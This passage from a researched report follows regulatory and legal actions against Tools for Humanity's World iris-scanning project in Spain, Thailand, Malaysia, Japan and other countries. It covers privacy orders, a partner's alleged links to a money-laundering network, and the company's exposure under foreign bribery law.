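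TFH then became more conciliatory. It announced age checks and the deletion option, and it agreed to stay out of Spain for the time being, according to AEPD's *Worldcoin commits to stop its activity in Spain*. But it still argued its case. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin calls truce with AEPD ahead of GDPR compliance decision* describes a company survey of 21,000 people in Spain in which 90% wanted World to resume operations there. Because the company wants to return, the survey is better evidence of its public relations strategy than of Spanish opinion.

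Portugal's data protection authority published recommendations on protecting biometric data that March, according to IAPP's *Spain's National Court backs AEPD's Worldcoin decision* (2024), and later that month ordered a 90-day halt to the scanning. It also sent BayLDA comments on the first draft of the Bavarian decision, and the Foundation replied to those comments in writing. The current status of the Portuguese case is unclear.

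By 2025 TFH was preparing its return to Spain much more carefully, holding technical meetings with the AEPD and handing over its assessments of the privacy risks. In an email of 23 January 2026, which AEPD's *Advertencia* (2026) reproduces, TFH's data protection officer announced a new location in Barcelona for February. Users there would receive benefits such as digital subscriptions instead of tokens, which would have removed one of the regulators' long-standing worries. TFH GmbH had also taken over from the Foundation as the company legally responsible for Orb data from Spain, and the officer wrote that a newer version of the split-code system would anonymise data once they left the Orb. The officer proposed a meeting on 3 or 4 March, after the planned opening.

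The AEPD replied with a formal warning on 13 February (PPC Land, *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks*, 2026). TFH still argued that it did not identify anyone, and the AEPD still thought TFH was probably processing biometric data. The authority was also unpersuaded by TFH's claim that people now held their own data on their devices, because they could apparently access it only through TFH's app. It found that TFH had not resolved whether the scanning was necessary and proportionate, including whether a method without biometrics would suffice.

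Such a warning does not prohibit anything, but three days later the AEPD said that TFH had postponed the relaunch, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026). Burt (2026) reports in *Yoti withdrawing ID app from Spain to avoid undermining biometric security* that another identity company, Yoti, was withdrawing its ID app from Spain that September while it appealed a 950,000 euro fine from the AEPD. There is no sign that TFH has opened in Barcelona since the warning, and Spain was not among the five countries it chose in June.

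## Asia: Thailand and the search for government partners

In Thailand, a local company called TIDC Worldverse asked officials for permission to run World, whereas in Europe TFH had argued with the authorities largely in its own name. Much of the later trouble in Thailand came from TIDC Worldverse's connections.

### A partner with a ministry behind it

In March 2024 Thailand's Ministry of Digital Economy and Society signed a memorandum of understanding with Prime Opportunity Fund, an investment fund registered in Singapore, to create the Thailand International Digital Business and Finance Center (TIDC), a pilot zone where digital businesses would operate under special rules. According to Thairath's *Evidence and Timeline Reveal Ministry of Digital Economy-Singapore Fund MOU* (2025), the ministry asked three government offices on 26 March for comments. The next day the attorney general's office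 objected that the developers would own all the intellectual property. The ministry signed that day, in front of the digital minister, the agriculture minister and a man known as Ben Smith, according to Thairath's *DSI Prepares to Summon Thammanat and Narumon as Witnesses in MOU Case* (2026).

The plan covered cryptocurrency, fast visas for 500 foreign IT workers, and online sports gambling, which is illegal in Thailand. Biometric Update's *Thailand suspected money-laundering scheme investigation pulls in World* notes that the plan did not mention World or TFH.

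TIDC Worldverse belonged to a holding company that grew out of this plan. TIDC began using the ministry's logo in October 2024, so a foreign company looking for a Thai partner could easily have taken it for a semi-official body.

The logo did not help much with the agencies that issue permits. On 13 January 2025 TIDC Worldverse asked the Electronic Transactions Development Agency for permission to run World ID in Thailand, and the agency refused ten days later. TIDC then asked Thailand's privacy authority, the Personal Data Protection Committee (PDPC), for permission to collect iris data, which the PDPC refused on 14 February. World went ahead anyway and had more than 100 scanning locations by October. In June TIDC wrote to a politician who has served as deputy prime minister and digital minister, proposing talks and mentioning its plans for World ID and Worldcoin.

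The refusals may not have made the scanning illegal. Chaichanok Chidchob, who later became digital minister, treats the project as unauthorised, but a spokesman for Thai investigators said in January 2026 that the country had not yet defined iris scanning as illegal. It is unclear whether TIDC Worldverse told TFH about the refusals. If it did, TFH knew that the privacy authority objected before most of the scanning took place.

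### The man known as Ben Smith

In late September 2025, Whale Hunting, an investigative outlet run by the media company Project Brazen, began a series about Benjamin Mauerberger, a South African businessman who also uses the name Ben Smith. The series accuses him of running a $1.5 billion money laundering network with ties to scam centres in Cambodia. Whale Hunting's *STATE CAPTURE* alleges that he was behind the ministry's agreement and that the agreement gave him a role in writing Thailand's digital finance laws.

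The alleged connection to TFH starts with Capital Asia Investments, a Singapore firm that Whale Hunting says Mauerberger uses as a front. The firm manages Prime Opportunity Fund, and one of the firm's executives signed the memorandum for the fund. The fund and the ministry created the TIDC group, which includes TIDC Worldverse. Chaichanok said that TFH had contracts with TIDC, but when reporters asked him how everything fitted together, he told them to "connect the dots yourself". The business records and the minister's account support most of these steps. The step that depends most on Whale Hunting's reporting is Mauerberger's control of the Singapore firm.

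Mauerberger says "I have never committed any crime", according to Daily Maverick, a South African news site, which also reports that he is wanted in Thailand and that the United States has flagged him in its efforts against online fraud gangs. In December 2025 the US House Foreign Affairs Committee added him to a list of foreigners who could face sanctions. In Thailand, Whale Hunting and an opposition member of parliament faced defamation charges for linking a businessman to the network, according to Global Voices' *Defamation charges filed against those who exposed the billion-dollar scam network* (2025). The charges and the sanctions list don't establish whether the accusations are true.

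Whale Hunting was much milder about TFH, writing in *Sam Altman's Worldcoin Partnered with $1.5 Billion Criminal Network in Thailand* that the company "unwittingly became entangled" with the network, which apparently used World's name to look respectable. An outlet that ran that headline had good reason to accuse TFH of more if it had the evidence, so "unwittingly" deserves some credence. Biometric Update also thought, in January 2026, that the public evidence pointed to an unsuspecting party, but both outlets were judging from outside the company.

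### The order to delete 1.2 million people's data

The PDPC had noted risks in the project on 17 May 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Data Protection Committee ordered suspension and deletion of iris-scan records*, but Thailand's securities regulator and cybercrime police carried out the first raid. In October they raided a WLD exchange service beside an Orb location, alleging that it was running a digital asset business without a licence, an offence that carries up to five years in prison. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin exchange in Thailand raided by regulators, arrest made* (2025) reported that the government announced the arrest of people working for World, while the company said that the person arrested had no affiliation with World or TFH.

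On 20 November the digital ministry cancelled its memorandum with the Singapore fund. Four days later, the ministry and the PDPC announced an order to stop the iris scanning and delete the data of 1.2 million people.

The PDPC gave the order, although Biometric Update's *Thailand shuts down World iris scanning operation, orders deletion of biometrics* attributes it to the National Health Security Office, as do later articles on the site. This is almost certainly a mistake. The same article says that TFH's Thai operation paused scanning to comply with the PDPC's orders. The Nation's *Thailand orders halt to iris-scan crypto scheme, deletes 1.2m biometric records* (2025) and Smalley's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* (2025) both name the PDPC, and Thai investigators later said that the PDPC had referred the case to them.

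Reports also differ on who received the order. Smalley writes that the PDPC ordered TFH to delete the scans, whereas Tortermvasana and Leesa-nguansuk (2025) name TIDC Worldverse in their Bangkok Post report, *PDPC tells firm to halt iris scan service*. The Bangkok Post's version seems more likely, since TIDC Worldverse had applied for the permits and ran the service locally. Who received the order could matter a good deal to TFH if Thailand imposes penalties, which it was still considering in November.

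The PDPC had two main objections. First, it thought people had not consented freely, because the operator rewarded them with tokens for agreeing to a scan. Second, the operator said it was only checking whether people were human, yet its system turned away anyone who came back for a second scan. The PDPC took this as a sign that the system could identify individuals, which people had not agreed to. The Bavarian authority had reasoned similarly about iris codes. The second objection is harder for World to fix because World cannot let people enrol twice, whereas it could pay them in something other than tokens.

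The authorities also found organised groups that paid people to have their irises scanned so that somebody else could collect the tokens. This is a problem for World's business as well as for privacy, because the Orb can verify that a different person opened each account but not that the same person is still using it. One buyer could therefore control dozens of accounts.

The operator replied that it had complied with all Thai rules and that the suspension could affect "millions of users" who relied on the service for protection against fraud. It promised further talks with the ministry and the PDPC and planned to challenge the order in court. There is no sign that scanning has resumed.

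### The searches in January 2026

Thailand's Department of Special Investigation (DSI), which handles major criminal cases, searched five places in Bangkok on 8 January 2026: three TIDC companies (including TIDC Worldverse), a listed company called M Vision, and a house. At M Vision, officers seized documents and four iris scanners, according to the DSI's *DSI launches operation to search 5 locations* (2026). They wanted to know whether the scanners held Thai people's iris data and whether anyone had sent such data abroad.

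Some of the companies' directors denied collecting iris data but also said they had deleted it. The DSI's spokesman said investigators were sceptical and had found evidence suggesting some connection to Ben Smith, but had not confirmed that any of the companies was linked to him. The DSI planned to call two politicians who had attended the 2024 signing, Thammanat Prompao and Narumon Pinyosinwat, as witnesses, not suspects.

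By the end of the month, the Department of Special Investigation (DSI) was more definite about the memorandum. It said in *MOJ, MDES, and DSI updated on the case of World Coin* (2026) that the companies behind the iris project had links to the memorandum and to TIDC. It had also found irregularities in how the project distributed cryptocurrency from abroad. The case concerns possible offences under Thailand's computer crime law. If the DSI finds that officials did anything wrong, the National Anti-Corruption Commission will take over that part of the case. Neither DSI announcement names TFH or describes a bribe.

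The case had also become part of a fight between political parties. Two days before the searches, a parliamentary candidate from the Bhumjaithai party said he would file complaints against Prasert Chandraruangthong, who had been digital minister when the ministry signed the memorandum, according to Thairath's *Bhumjaithai to File Complaints with DSI and NACC Against Prasert* (2026). Prasert was secretary-general of a rival party, Pheu Thai. Bhumjaithai had an obvious interest in making the memorandum look bad, but that does not explain the refused permits or the PDPC's order.

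### The bribery question and the Sidley Austin review

Accusations that a business partner bribed Thai officials are dangerous for an American company because of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA). According to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, the act bans corruptly paying a government official, or offering, promising or authorising such a payment, to influence a decision for business purposes.

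The FCPA also covers payments to a go-between if the company knows that some of the money will go to an official. A company that sees a high probability of this and avoids finding out can count as knowing, unless it actually believes that no such payment will happen. Companies therefore investigate their agents and partners before signing with them, especially when a partner's main attraction is its access to officials.

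Nishimura & Asahi (2025) describe a case in which an American company had to answer for bribes paid by its Thai subsidiary. The bribes included envelopes of 20,000 baht, a set of golf clubs and luxury trips to Switzerland, and involved intermediaries and officials at three Thai government bodies. TFH's position differs in at least one important way, because TIDC Worldverse represented TFH but does not appear to have been its subsidiary. Prosecutors would therefore have more to prove about what TFH knew and authorised.

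TFH hired the law firm Sidley Austin in 2025 to assess whether its Thai business could have violated the FCPA. Business Insider reported this in June 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Tools for Humanity hired two law firms to probe bribery*. The second firm, O'Melveny & Myers, reviewed company spending unrelated to governments. TFH told Business Insider that it had not known Mauerberger's real identity or the allegations against him. It said that once it learned of them, it hired Sidley, cut ties and introduced "more robust due diligence measures for vetting business partners".

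TFH also said that it was not aware of any facts establishing a violation. This is the company's own statement, although Biometric Update's wording makes it sound like a finding by Sidley, whose conclusions do not appear to be public. The statement leaves open whether somebody else in the Thai venture paid officials, which TFH may not be able to find out. Ignorance of Ben Smith's real name also does not settle the FCPA question, which is about what TFH knew of any payments.

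There is little public evidence of a violation by TFH. The accusations against Mauerberger concern bribes to Thai politicians and bureaucrats in general, and none of the reports identifies a payment made to help World. The ministry signed its memorandum almost ten months before TIDC Worldverse's first recorded application for World ID. Both agencies refused to grant World's permits, so any bribe paid to get them failed.

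A prosecutor might still be interested that World operated for months after those refusals while TIDC was writing to a senior politician about it. The PDPC took six months after noting risks to issue an order. Somebody may have been protecting the project, but regulators are often this slow without any bribery.

There is no sign that American authorities have opened a case against TFH. The Trump administration paused FCPA enforcement in 2025, and Nephew argues in *A Year Later* (2026) that the pause and staffing cuts have weakened American anti-corruption enforcement. But prosecutions have continued, and on 30 October 2026 a former sales manager at an aircraft maintenance company pleaded guilty in an FCPA case, more than fourteen years after his employer settled with the Justice Department (Morrison Foerster, *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026*, 2026). TFH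 therefore cannot assume that the lack of visible action so far means the risk has gone.

### Malaysia and Japan

TFH also looked for government partners directly. In 2024 it reportedly reached an agreement with MIMOS, Malaysia's state research agency. Such a deal could be more useful to TFH than a permit, because a state agency that builds on World's technology has a reason to want it to survive. But it is unclear what either side promised or whether anything came of the agreement. In November 2025, Biometric Update described Malaysia as perhaps the one exception to the regulatory resistance World had met everywhere else. But seven months later, TFH chose five countries to concentrate on, and Malaysia was not among them.

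In Japan, TFH's known partner is a private company, MEDIROM. Mobile ID World's *Tools for Humanity Reportedly Conducting Layoffs as World App Revenue Lags* says MEDIROM has been bringing Orbs to thousands of retail sites, with a little over 20,000 iris authentications in total. If the rollout has reached thousands of sites, that is only a handful per site. But the arrangement does not depend on a minister staying in office, which must have looked like an advantage after Thailand. It is unclear whether TFH has sought a formal agreement with the government of Japan, Taiwan or Singapore.

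### Four other regulators

South Korea imposed the mildest of the penalties, a fine of about $830,000 for alleged privacy violations. TFH still made the country one of its five priority markets in 2026. The Thai PDPC, however, counted South Korea among the countries that had suspended similar technology. If there was a suspension, TFH evidently did not expect it to be permanent.

The Philippine order of October 2025 was closer to the Thai one. The National Privacy Commission found the privacy notice and consent form vague and ambiguous, which made it hard for people to know how to withdraw consent or have their data erased, according to Hogan Lovells' *Philippines orders halt to biometric data collection by Global Identity Platform*. The OECD's *Philippines Halts AI Iris-Scanning Over Data Privacy Violations* (2025) adds that the commission objected to excessive data collection. TFH could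 rewrite its forms quickly, but collecting less data would be difficult because its system relies on data from each person's iris. TFH contested the order, and there is no sign that scanning has resumed.

Investigators had raided six Orb locations in Hong Kong by April 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Worldcoin Eyes OpenAI Partnership Despite Regulatory Setbacks* (2024). DL News reported on 22 May that the authorities had told the project to cease operations. Indonesia also stopped the scanning, and in November 2025 Smalley still listed it among the countries with a ban. It is unclear how TFH responded in either place or whether scanning has resumed.
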